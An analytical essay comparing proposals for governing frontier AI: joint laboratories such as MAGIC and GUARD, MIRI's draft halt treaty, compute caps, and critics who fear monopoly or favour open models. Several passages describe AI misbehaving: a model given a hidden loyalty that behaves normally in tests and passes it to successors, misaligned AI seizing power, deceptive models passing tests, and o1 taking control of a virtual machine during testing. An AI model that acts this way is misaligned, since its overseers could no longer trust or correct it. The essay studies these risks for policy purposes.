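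He also gave a reason for creating GUARD that bears directly on the complaint against Big Tech. "By default, this is a technology that concentrates power", he said, because whoever controls it could automate huge amounts of labour and gain economic and military strength. GUARD is meant to prevent one party from keeping these gains for itself by committing its members to share them. Sharing would help distribute wealth, but it would not settle who makes the decisions, since a country could receive every medicine GUARD discovered and still have no say in what GUARD built next.

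Docker raised the related worry that a body able to forbid technology everywhere would be authoritarian. Miotti answered that people already accept a ban on building nuclear weapons in their backyards, and that nobody considers this totalitarian. This is a fair defence of the ban but a less convincing defence of GUARD, because banning private bombs doesn't settle who should control the official ones.

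### The science that Phase 2 needs

Miotti hopes that scientists will eventually be able to measure intelligence as they measure temperature. They could then work out how much intelligence would make an AI uncontrollable, subtract a safety margin, and build up to that limit. Today, developers can roughly predict that a model with ten times more compute will be better, but not at what point it will learn to persuade people or write software as well as a professional.

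Phase 2 also calls for formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They have done this for some military helicopter and nuclear software. Miotti does not expect a complete proof for a general AI system soon and suggests starting with particular components or with proofs that hold under certain conditions, such as a fixed amount of compute and no internet access. Specialised AI could help with the mathematics.

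Docker doubted that theory would come first, since engineers built steam engines long before physicists understood them. Miotti conceded that companies are already building AI without a theory. But he replied that a steam engine that explodes destroys one factory, and its makers can learn from the accident, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. How strong this reply is depends on whether one accepts his view of the danger or expects AI accidents to remain local.

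The order of the phases creates a difficulty, though, because Phase 0 outlaws superintelligence before regulators have the science to determine where it begins, which comes only in Phase 2. Until then, they would have to rely on compute limits and comparisons with human workers.

### Better algorithms and reluctant states

An early objection to the plan was that inspectors cannot stop algorithmic progress by watching large data centres, since a researcher can discover a better training method on a modest computer. Suppose that such discoveries halved the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every year. The hundred-chip data centre described above, which needs three years to train such a model today, would need less than five months three years from now.

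Miotti agrees that compute is an imperfect measure. He cites the "Chinchilla" research, which led to much better models for the same compute by changing how developers balanced a model's size against its training data. He also cites o1, which performs better because it does more computing when it answers a question. His remedy is to test AI systems on remote workers' real tasks. Regulators would treat a system that outperformed those workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it had used. The bans on self-improvement and breakout would also apply to systems of any size.

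These additions would help with companies that cooperate, but much less with a hidden developer, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know about and a small data centre is easy to overlook. Lowering the compute limits, as MAGIC would have done, leads towards the intrusive future Miotti wants to avoid.

The incentives to join are another weak point. In June 2025 Apart Research, an organisation that hosts short research contests, held one on finding flaws in *A Narrow Path*. A reviewer commended one entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Giftson T, 2025), for pointing out the lack of incentives to join the treaty in Phase 0. Miotti would presumably answer that GUARD is an incentive, and that every country is safer if nobody builds superintelligence. But GUARD doesn't arrive until Phase 1, so countries would have to restrict their companies first and trust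 that the laboratory and its benefits would follow.

A reader of the original announcement suggested that the industry might find the plan easier to accept if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions. The money would be useful, but shareholders would expect a return. GUARD would then have a commercial motive to release products quickly, and its supporters blame that same motive for the behaviour of OpenAI and its competitors.

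### How the treaty might fare in China

Another participant in the Apart Research contest examined what might happen if China signed the treaty, focusing on Phase 0. This phase relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians. These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The author doubts that a Chinese regulator could use such powers against a company that the government wanted to succeed. The regulator might begin by overlooking a small omission in a report and end up hiding a dangerous project.

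Local officials could be an obstacle even if the central government were sincere. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their region. The study cites China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They stopped only after Beijing sent its own inspectors.

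Companies might also deceive regulators. A developer could train several models, each below the legal limit, and then merge them into a much stronger one. The study notes that two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3, came close to the performance of larger Western systems with far less compute, so compute limits may become less and less effective.

The author's last concern is that China's interests could change. Losing access to foreign chips would be a serious punishment for China only until it can make its own. The United States is already free of this threat, and the author suspects that the US may be the greater obstacle to a treaty at present. *A Narrow Path* does not deal with countries that defect until Phase 1, by which time they may have started to cheat.

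The study recommends changing the treaty rather than abandoning the idea. The author would copy for AI the arrangement China has for nuclear regulators, who are competent and accept international inspections but are not independent of the Communist Party. The study also recommends that states offer rewards from the start, such as access to chips, influential positions in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI. This advice is sensible and would bring much of Phase 1 forward. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from other industries and from one person's entry in a short contest. Evasion by companies and favouritism by local politicians are also familiar problems in democracies.

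### What ControlAI has asked for since

In its 2025 Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI asks governments for measures closer to ordinary regulation. It wants countries to turn their AI safety institutes, which mostly study and test models, into independent regulators with legal powers. Companies would need licences for large training runs and data centres, and also to build applications on a licensed model. This last type of licence would be granted automatically if the application didn't make the model more capable. A safety board could order the shutdown of any model. For serious violations, the regulator could delete a company's systems and prosecute those responsible.

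The brief contains all four prohibitions of Phase 0. The one on breakout is now very broad, because the regulator could forbid an AI to use outside networks even when its developer permits it. The brief does not include GUARD or any other joint laboratory, and it reserves no level of compute for a public body. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could continue to build large models under licence as long as the models stayed short of superintelligence. These requests are easy to reconcile with attacks on Big Tech, because they would put the companies under public supervision without creating a single developer to replace them.

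The brief doesn't explain why it leaves out the laboratory, but its subject is national regulators, who belong to Phase 0, so the omission doesn't show that ControlAI has abandoned GUARD. The group's public campaign in Britain was similarly limited. Its petition, reproduced in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By then the group had briefed more than 70 lawmakers.

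Others were still considering a joint laboratory in May 2025, when a panel that included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published recommendations for the UN General Assembly. The panel proposed a convention with different rules for different levels of risk. The convention might include joint research facilities for the riskier kinds of AGI.

In an earlier post from November 2024, dw2 distinguishes between letting one organisation work towards superintelligence and banning everyone from doing so until it is clearly safe. MAGIC leaned towards letting one organisation do it. ControlAI's 2025 requests amount to a ban for everyone, and Miotti called for an international ban in a June 2026 essay.

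## Safety advocates who want a ban and no joint developer

Some of those who most want companies to stop working towards superintelligence do not want an international laboratory to build it either. They share Miotti's fear of losing control and his wish for a worldwide limit on compute, but they object to MAGIC's exemption, which would let one organisation exceed that limit.

### The case against an exemption

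When Miotti published his draft treaty in 2023, one reader noticed that it exempted no laboratory and argued that it never should. The reader reasoned that states would set a limit because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, so if exceeding it might be dangerous for others, it would be dangerous for MAGIC too. If the limit were low enough for anyone to exceed safely, governments would want to exceed it for their own important projects. The reader also thought an exemption would be hard to defend in public. People can accept that nobody may go further, even to cure cancer, but they are less likely to accept that the work could kill everyone and that a more responsible group will therefore do it for them.

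Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a similar argument in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an international institute would need a ban everywhere else to have time to do its work. Even with such a ban, they see no use for the institute, which they compare to a team of alchemists who can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can.

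The reader's dilemma depends on the assumption that the danger comes only from the size of the model. A defender of MAGIC would say that the danger also depends on how well the developer understands the model, how closely it watches the training run, and whether it is willing to stop. Miotti's comparison with high-containment laboratories fits this reply, since states let such laboratories do work that would be reckless elsewhere. If AI is similar, a careful developer could safely build some models that a hurried one could not, and exempting the careful developer makes sense.

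Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no amount of care is enough to build superintelligence safely with present methods. If they are right, their objection rules out a joint project to build superintelligence. It is much weaker against a laboratory that studies models slightly stronger than those already on sale. MAGIC was supposed to stop whenever it could not prove its next model safe, so if it kept to that rule, it might sit idle for years and do no harm. The danger is that its member governments would grow impatient and relax the rule.

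### MIRI's agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary. The team considered other options, including a joint development project, but concluded that only a halt was acceptable because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

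The treaty would treat training runs differently according to their size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance and hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list.
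- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- For models that already exist, nobody may carry out a further training run of more than 10^23 FLOP.

The last rule deals with a problem that MAGIC's compute cap left open. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP and had published many for anyone to download. Miotti's draft would have outlawed every copy. MIRI's team accepts that states cannot stop people from using these models and tries only to prevent large improvements to them. The rule applies to each run separately, so a company could apply for several runs in a row, but the inspectors could refuse. The team's FLOP count also includes the 16-bit operations that Miotti's definition missed.

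Small training runs are easier to hide than large ones, so the treaty also regulates chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Owners could still use it to run existing models. Each country would have 120 days to find and gather its clusters and submit a register of them, which it would then update at least every 90 days. By the team's calculation, 16 H100s working at half their maximum speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore escape monitoring fairly easily, but would take a long time to break the ban.

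Finding the small clusters would be hard. The team expects governments to find those with over 10,000 chips on the first day and those with over 1,000 by the tenth. It allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which exceeds the 120-day deadline in its own treaty.

The limits on research are the most unusual part of the treaty. The team cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore prohibit or closely supervise work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

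To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The team thinks this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It admits that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The plan addresses the problem of better algorithms more seriously than *A Narrow Path* does, but it means policing what scientists study.

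The agreement also has exemptions. Its technical body could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. These exemptions depend on what a system is for, while MAGIC's depended on who was building it. Exempting systems by purpose is easier to defend, because a large model for steering cars is less likely to take over the world than a general one. But officials would still have to judge which systems were safe, and the agreement uses compute limits because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

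### Red lines and an inspector instead of a CERN

The 2026 LessWrong essay against a "CERN for AI" reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. Its author thinks that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. The author wants a treaty now that sets "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross, followed by a body like the IAEA to check that countries comply. The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not ask for such a body. Its drafters considered including one but left it out, mainly because red lines are easier for the public to understand and would attract more support.

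The essay argues that supporters of a joint laboratory face a dilemma. The version governments might realistically fund is a new laboratory that would lag behind the companies. A pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but the author considers it unrealistic because the chief executives' egos are too large and even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist. The author would support such a merger if it were an option.

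This is a good argument against spending safety campaigners' time on a European laboratory. It is weaker against MAGIC or GUARD, because the treaty MIRI wants is unrealistic too. MIRI's own team says the political will for it does not exist. One advantage of red lines is that states can adopt them one at a time, and the companies had already agreed at an AI summit in Seoul to define thresholds of intolerable risk. The author admits that OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is inadequate, and so wants the red lines to be binding.

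The essay also claims that agreements normally come before institutions. The ozone treaties fit this pattern reasonably well, but the essay's nuclear example does not, because states agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. An AI inspectorate could likewise start by checking voluntary commitments, before countries agreed on any red lines.

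An inspectorate, like the licences that ControlAI now asks for, would leave the companies in business. For people who mainly object to private firms making these decisions, it would be only a partial remedy, though it would let an outsider overrule the firms.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also leaves room for the companies. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that the United States and China each decide not to build superintelligence, then make an agreement with other countries to enforce that decision. His cap on training compute starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's and twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A second cap would limit how fast a system could run to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the output of 100,000 H100s at full speed.

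Caps this high would not prevent AGI, so Aguirre relies on the law to discourage it. Companies would be liable for any harm from a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, even if they had not been negligent, and in some cases their executives could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was controllable. Governments would also require licences once they had set up regulators. Aguirre hopes that executives who are personally at risk will not build AGI until they can control it. Liability might deter a company that fears having to pay for its failures, but courts can do nothing after a failure that kills everyone, so the caps would have to prevent the worst cases.

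### How much of the contradiction remains

Supporters of a universal ban can attack Big Tech without asking for a bigger monopoly. MIRI's agreement makes this connection explicitly, arguing that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold the most powerful technology in history, with few ways to stop them from keeping power permanently. Under a ban, no company, government or consortium would have it.

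In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some governments might go ahead regardless, so the treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement. MIRI's draft treaty would let members respond to a violation with sanctions, then with cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. Members could take the same measures against countries that never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

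Most of this power would belong to an Executive Council whose members would be, "initially and perhaps ultimately", the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. Together, the two members could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. A university in Paris or Lagos that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to accept them.

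The Council would also struggle to police its own members. It acts by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also veto condemnation of a military strike it had carried out. MIRI's team expects the two countries to watch each other using their own intelligence services, which might protect them from each other but gives little protection to anyone else.

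The Council could forbid, inspect and punish, which is a great deal of power, but MAGIC would also have owned the strongest AI in the world. People who fear what a single body might do with superintelligence therefore have good reason to prefer the Council, as long as neither member builds it in secret. There is less reason to prefer it for those who object to unaccountable power in general, since most of the world's people would have no vote in either member's government.

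The enforcer might also need more power over time. In August 2025 the team thought existing models could not yet do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments will also have to monitor what people use them for, which the team acknowledges would be more invasive.

A halt might not weaken the companies either. They could keep selling models already trained above 10^24 FLOP, while a newcomer could not lawfully train an equally large one from scratch. Openly published models would provide some competition, and no company could extend its lead by training a bigger model. But the treaty could preserve the current leaders' advantage for as long as it was in force, so a critic who cares mainly about market power would need another remedy.

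### Who develops AI when the ban ends

MIRI's team suggests that states might lift the ban once alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls existed against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A further condition might be "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". This brings the joint project back at the end of the plan, but the phrase leaves open who would own it. A company or a single government could run a project that the rest of the world monitored. Aguirre thinks humanity might one day choose to build controllable AGI, after a worldwide discussion and "not in a race between tech moguls", but he also does not say in the chapter who would build it.

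Finke (2026) covers this question in the most detail, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. An AI treaty needs more than rules for leaving early, because its supporters expect to resume development one day and will disagree about when that is safe.

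Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed on a compute cap, and grades the conditions under which they might raise it. "Accuracy" measures whether the condition would track the real danger, and "sovereignty" how much freedom it would leave to each state. Four of the seven grades are:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
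| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition; the cap stays unless all agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

The most accurate condition for lifting the ban is hard to specify. One option is to require a capable model that testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a system that nobody defeated on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of such testing. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. Companies eager to resume would also try to meet the wording of any condition rather than its purpose, and people who wanted the ban to continue might try to stop anyone from meeting the condition.

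A global project is easier to verify, since everyone can see whether it exists. Finke thinks it could balance progress against safety without the pressure of competition, give more people a say, and remain subject to whatever limits its members imposed. But its existence would not show that anyone had learned to control superintelligence, and the project would still have to decide when to go further. It might also become powerful compared with any single member state, which gives states a reason not to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

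Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original cap. Only one developer could then lawfully exceed a compute limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it gave scientists time to learn how to control systems above that limit, which would answer the alchemist objection. Waiting would not make the project's directors more accountable unless states also used the time to agree on how to govern the project. MIRI's team lists the concentration of power among the problems to solve during the halt but has not yet proposed a solution.

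The proposals also differ in what would happen if governments could not agree. Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members rejected them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. A lasting disagreement would therefore end the ban and allow companies to start racing again. MIRI's treaty has no end date, so the same disagreement would leave the United States and China in charge of the world's AI chips indefinitely.

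## Critics who fear a single project more than large companies

MIRI's team rejects a joint laboratory because it thinks nobody could control what the laboratory built. Other critics worry that if the laboratory succeeded, its directors would control the most powerful technology in the world, and the law would forbid anyone else from catching up. They think a handful of competing companies is bad, but that one project without competitors could be worse, whoever owns it.

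### How a few people could seize power

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many helpers. A general needs soldiers who will obey him, and a president who refuses to leave office needs officials, police and judges to cooperate. Coups can fail when enough of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could do the helpers' work, so their refusal would no longer matter.

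They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey him, and then order illegal acts without having to persuade anyone. A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty to one person, so that it served him while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and a government could later unknowingly buy systems that served the same person. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use many copies of it to plan, hack and design weapons, while their opponents had weaker systems or none.

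A single project does the most to worsen the problem of exclusive access. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that a company that withholds its best system risks losing customers to a competitor that sells one. A monopoly can keep its best system to itself without that risk, which leaves the rest of the world with less AI to defend itself or improve people's lives.

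Hidden loyalties would also be harder to find, because fewer independent experts would have the skill and motive to expose them. Under MAGIC, all the most powerful lawful systems would have come from one laboratory, so a loyalty that someone inserted early might have spread to all of them.

Whether a single project would make openly loyal systems more likely depends on who commands it. Forethought considers an American-led project, which it expects to be closely tied to the White House, partly because a president has limited time to deal with several projects. MAGIC or GUARD would answer to several governments, so one president could not simply order its systems to obey him. But a worldwide monopoly would leave nobody outside it with comparable AI to resist a coup, whereas an American project would still face a Chinese rival.

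A supporter of a joint project might answer that power will end up in one place anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives this reply some support, arguing that if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI may be able to decide what happens to the rest of the world, and would share its power only if it chose to. Competition between companies would then merely select the winner, and a consortium of governments might be a better winner than a chief executive.

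The 2024 note disputes that a single winner is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. (This assumes that they split the same total revenue, which may shrink if they compete on price.) Governments can also get involved through defence contracts without merging the developers.

Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that it doesn't pull too far ahead. The leader might also have to sell its rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth as much "effective" compute as its best one, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI found, and better algorithms triple its effect each year, as MIRI's team assumes, a tenfold gap is a lead of about ten months. Rivals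 ten months behind would stay in business at the present speed of progress, but that lag might be far too long if AI were improving itself.

Under the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and independent groups would test whether the models refused. Auditors would search for hidden loyalties in each model, its training data and the code used to train it. Security measures would apply to senior executives too, so that they could not obtain an unrestricted version. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and would not let any one person command enough of it to seize power.

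An exclusive project would make some of this advice impossible to follow, because it would be the only supplier of the strongest systems. The three authors want governments to avoid centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary, and to make any central project "coup-proof". Forethought doubts that internal checks would be as reliable as competition. A company with competitors must keep selling its products to survive, but a monopoly would share its AI only as a matter of policy, and could reverse that policy once it was powerful enough.

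These critics are the clearest about what would change their minds. Forethought calls its view a best guess and lists ways it could be wrong. Governments might be unable to protect several companies from theft or stop them from racing, and China might not speed up in response to a merger. Someone might also design a single project that reliably sold access to its AI and could not stage a coup, though Forethought had seen no convincing design. AI takeover might also be so likely or so bad that it outweighs the danger of dictatorship.

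The last point matters most for the dispute with Miotti. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept everything the note says about coups and still prefer one project. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralisation, also admits that dispersed development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

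The two dangers are partly linked, though. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it without enough human helpers to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. So a supporter of MAGIC who cares only about extinction still has reason to worry about who could misuse it.

### The case for open development

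Other critics want as many people as possible to have access to powerful AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine-learning research and teaching group fast.ai, used this point to argue against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

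He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can never guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. The only way to offer such a guarantee is to keep the model private and let the public use it through a limited service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But the people inside the company still have the full model, which they can retrain, study and use for anything they like. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, those people will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the officials who regulate them.

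Others will then try to get the same advantage, perhaps by stealing the model, training their own, or working their way into the organisation that owns it or the department that oversees it. Howard thinks this kind of inequality tends to end in violence. He also warns that a board with the power to license frontier models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard's argument against licensing companies applies even more strongly to MAGIC. Several licensed companies would have full models and could expose each other's abuses, but MAGIC would have had no such rivals and would also have supervised the regulators. Anyone who stole its best model would have a weapon that no other laboratory could lawfully match, whereas a thief gains nothing by stealing a model that is already published.

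Howard would regulate the uses of AI, especially dangerous ones, and punish people who do harm with it. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and in some cases would require careful checks beforehand. He also wants society to support openly published models, so that experts in computer security or biological weapons can build defences with the same tools that attackers have. He cites the open-source movement as a precedent, since most websites already run on software that anyone may copy and inspect.

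Parts of the essay are weak. Howard wrote in 2023 that compute limits were unenforceable because video gamers owned more computing power than AI developers and could pool it over the internet. Miotti's point that the internet slows a scattered training run applies even more to home connections. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models while testing them, and OpenAI's o1 took control of a virtual machine during a test.

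Howard's argument depends more on his claim that "we have time". He relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent, and the progress of the past three years has made such confidence much harder to defend. If superintelligence is close and nobody can control it, publishing the strongest models would be disastrous, because no one can recall the copies. Howard also fears a permanent mistake, but from regulation, which he thinks could put society on a path it can never leave.

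The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as other important technologies have, and they expect people to remain in charge of it. They mainly recommend "resilience", or improving society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limits on who may have powerful AI. MAGIC would have been an extreme form of nonproliferation.

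Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument on the observation that a request to a model usually doesn't show what the user is planning. For example, a criminal might ask for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The request looks the same whether the purpose is fraud or marketing, so any rule strict enough to stop the criminal would also stop honest users. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training can stop the attack without restricting the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same approach would work in other fields. To prevent biological attacks, for example, they think governments should screen the purchases that someone would need to make a weapon.

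Defenders also benefit from having strong AI. Google, for example, has used language models to look for faults in open-source software so that programmers can fix them before attackers find them. Nonproliferation would deny such tools to many defenders, while determined attackers could still train their own. Under the MAGIC proposal, the project would have shared its safe results, but defenders would have had to wait for them, and a cautious laboratory might have refused to release a tool that finds software faults.

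In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If a better algorithm or a hidden data centre let someone get around the compute cap, a society that had relied on the cap would have few other defences ready.

According to Stephen Downes's summary, the essay identifies three features of extraordinary interventions. They restrict an activity because of harms that are only expected, burden people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government. MAGIC clearly has the first two. The third fits less well, since states would create MAGIC by treaty and their legislatures would presumably debate it. Downes reports that the main objection the essay considers is that resilience needs action and money from many more people than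 nonproliferation does. Banks, hospitals and software companies would all have to improve their defences, whereas a ban needs to restrain only a few developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a downside of their own approach. They argue that openly published AI would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but accept that it might "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it is not. They say nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence but would increase market concentration in the meantime. They call this tension "inescapable" and do not expect a compromise to resolve it.

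They choose resilience because they regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers think has a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements show whether it will. They expect organisations to test AI in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and to catch dangerous systems in the process. Evidence that companies skip these tests, or that deceptive models reliably pass them, would undermine their position. They also say that how fast people adopt AI is worth watching, because regulators might not have time to respond.

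*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a technology may arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. Its author still suspects that they are right about policy, because the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so they do not oppose regulation in general.

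Publishing a model also disperses less power than it might seem to. A university that downloads a very large model still needs a data centre to run it, and may have to rent one from Amazon or Microsoft. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into components that developers can open separately, including compute, data, source code and model weights (parameters). They conclude that openness should be used with precision.

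### A public project that depends on Big Tech

This dependence worries campaigners against monopoly, whose best-known organisations include the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute. In 2023 the AI Now Institute described AI development as "foundationally reliant" on resources that the largest technology companies control. It attributed the companies' advantage to their data, their computing power and their value to governments as national assets. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that the public cannot hold the AI industry to account without confronting the power of these companies.

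In its report, AI Now Institute compares the AI market to a casino in which "the house always wins". Large companies can afford to lose money on AI for years, and those that own data centres can profit from customers who may never make a profit. AI Now Institute is writing about private companies, but a public laboratory would also need data centres, and would become another customer if it rented them.

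This worry has already come up over a much smaller project, the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme to give academic researchers computing power. In an opinion piece for The Hill, several supporters reported that some critics of Big Tech rejected the idea for fear it would strengthen large technology companies. The supporters replied that the government should pay for commercial cloud services at first while it built public ones for the long term. This plan is reasonable, but it could easily stall before researchers move to the public services. Those who have spent years adapting their software to one company's cloud will not want to move, and legislators may lose interest in paying for an alternative.

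Governments could own all of GUARD and still depend on a cloud company that could raise its prices or delay an upgrade. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google can control other firms without buying them, through investments and the cloud services those firms use. Europe's EFAI laboratory will depend on AMD and other corporate partners from its first day.

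MAGIC would have avoided some of this by keeping its most sensitive computers at its own site. It would still have had to buy chips from the few companies that make suitable ones, but its monopoly would have helped it bargain, since no one else could lawfully have used so many chips for a single training run. Chip makers would not have depended entirely on MAGIC, because they could have gone on selling to companies that run existing models.

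Staff would be harder to replace, because a new frontier laboratory would have to recruit many of its researchers from the existing companies. They would bring skills, but also friendships, habits and sometimes shares from their old companies. Non-compete clauses like MAGIC's would stop them from going back to similar work, but would not make them give up their shares. An exclusive project could leave much the same people making the decisions, with a legal monopoly.

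Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* argues that governments should free themselves from the large companies by jointly building an alternative to their cloud, funded partly by a tax on those companies. It also argues that the public should decide democratically which technologies to develop, and that governments should use their purchases to support those choices. A joint project that owned its data centres and let the public set its priorities could meet these conditions. MAGIC would have struggled to give the public that control, because people cannot easily direct research that the law keeps secret from them.

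### Whether extinction warnings help the companies

Several critics also suspect that talk of extinction benefits the companies that safety campaigners say they oppose. Calling AI extremely dangerous implies that it is extremely powerful, which helps companies promote it. Governments may respond by requiring licences that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. They may also ask those companies for advice, since few other people know how to build frontier models.

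Narayanan and Kapoor made this charge in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. They expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders, and preferred that a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits build and test the best models. Howard added that many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that provoked his essay, had connections to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

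These connections are a good reason to examine the paper carefully, but they don't show that its warnings are false. Critics can have interests too. Howard quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, who called it "absurd" to spend all our time debating extinction. Gomez runs Cohere, an AI company that would have needed licences under the rules Howard opposed. Howard does not accuse the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of lying. He accepts their explanation that they build dangerous models because they think nobody can study the dangers without such models.

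Miotti and his colleagues can answer the charge by pointing out that MAGIC would have stopped OpenAI and its competitors from training new frontier models, and that Miotti's draft treaty would even have outlawed GPT-4. No sensible company would lobby for these measures to protect its profits. The charge is more convincing against a licensing system that large companies help to design.

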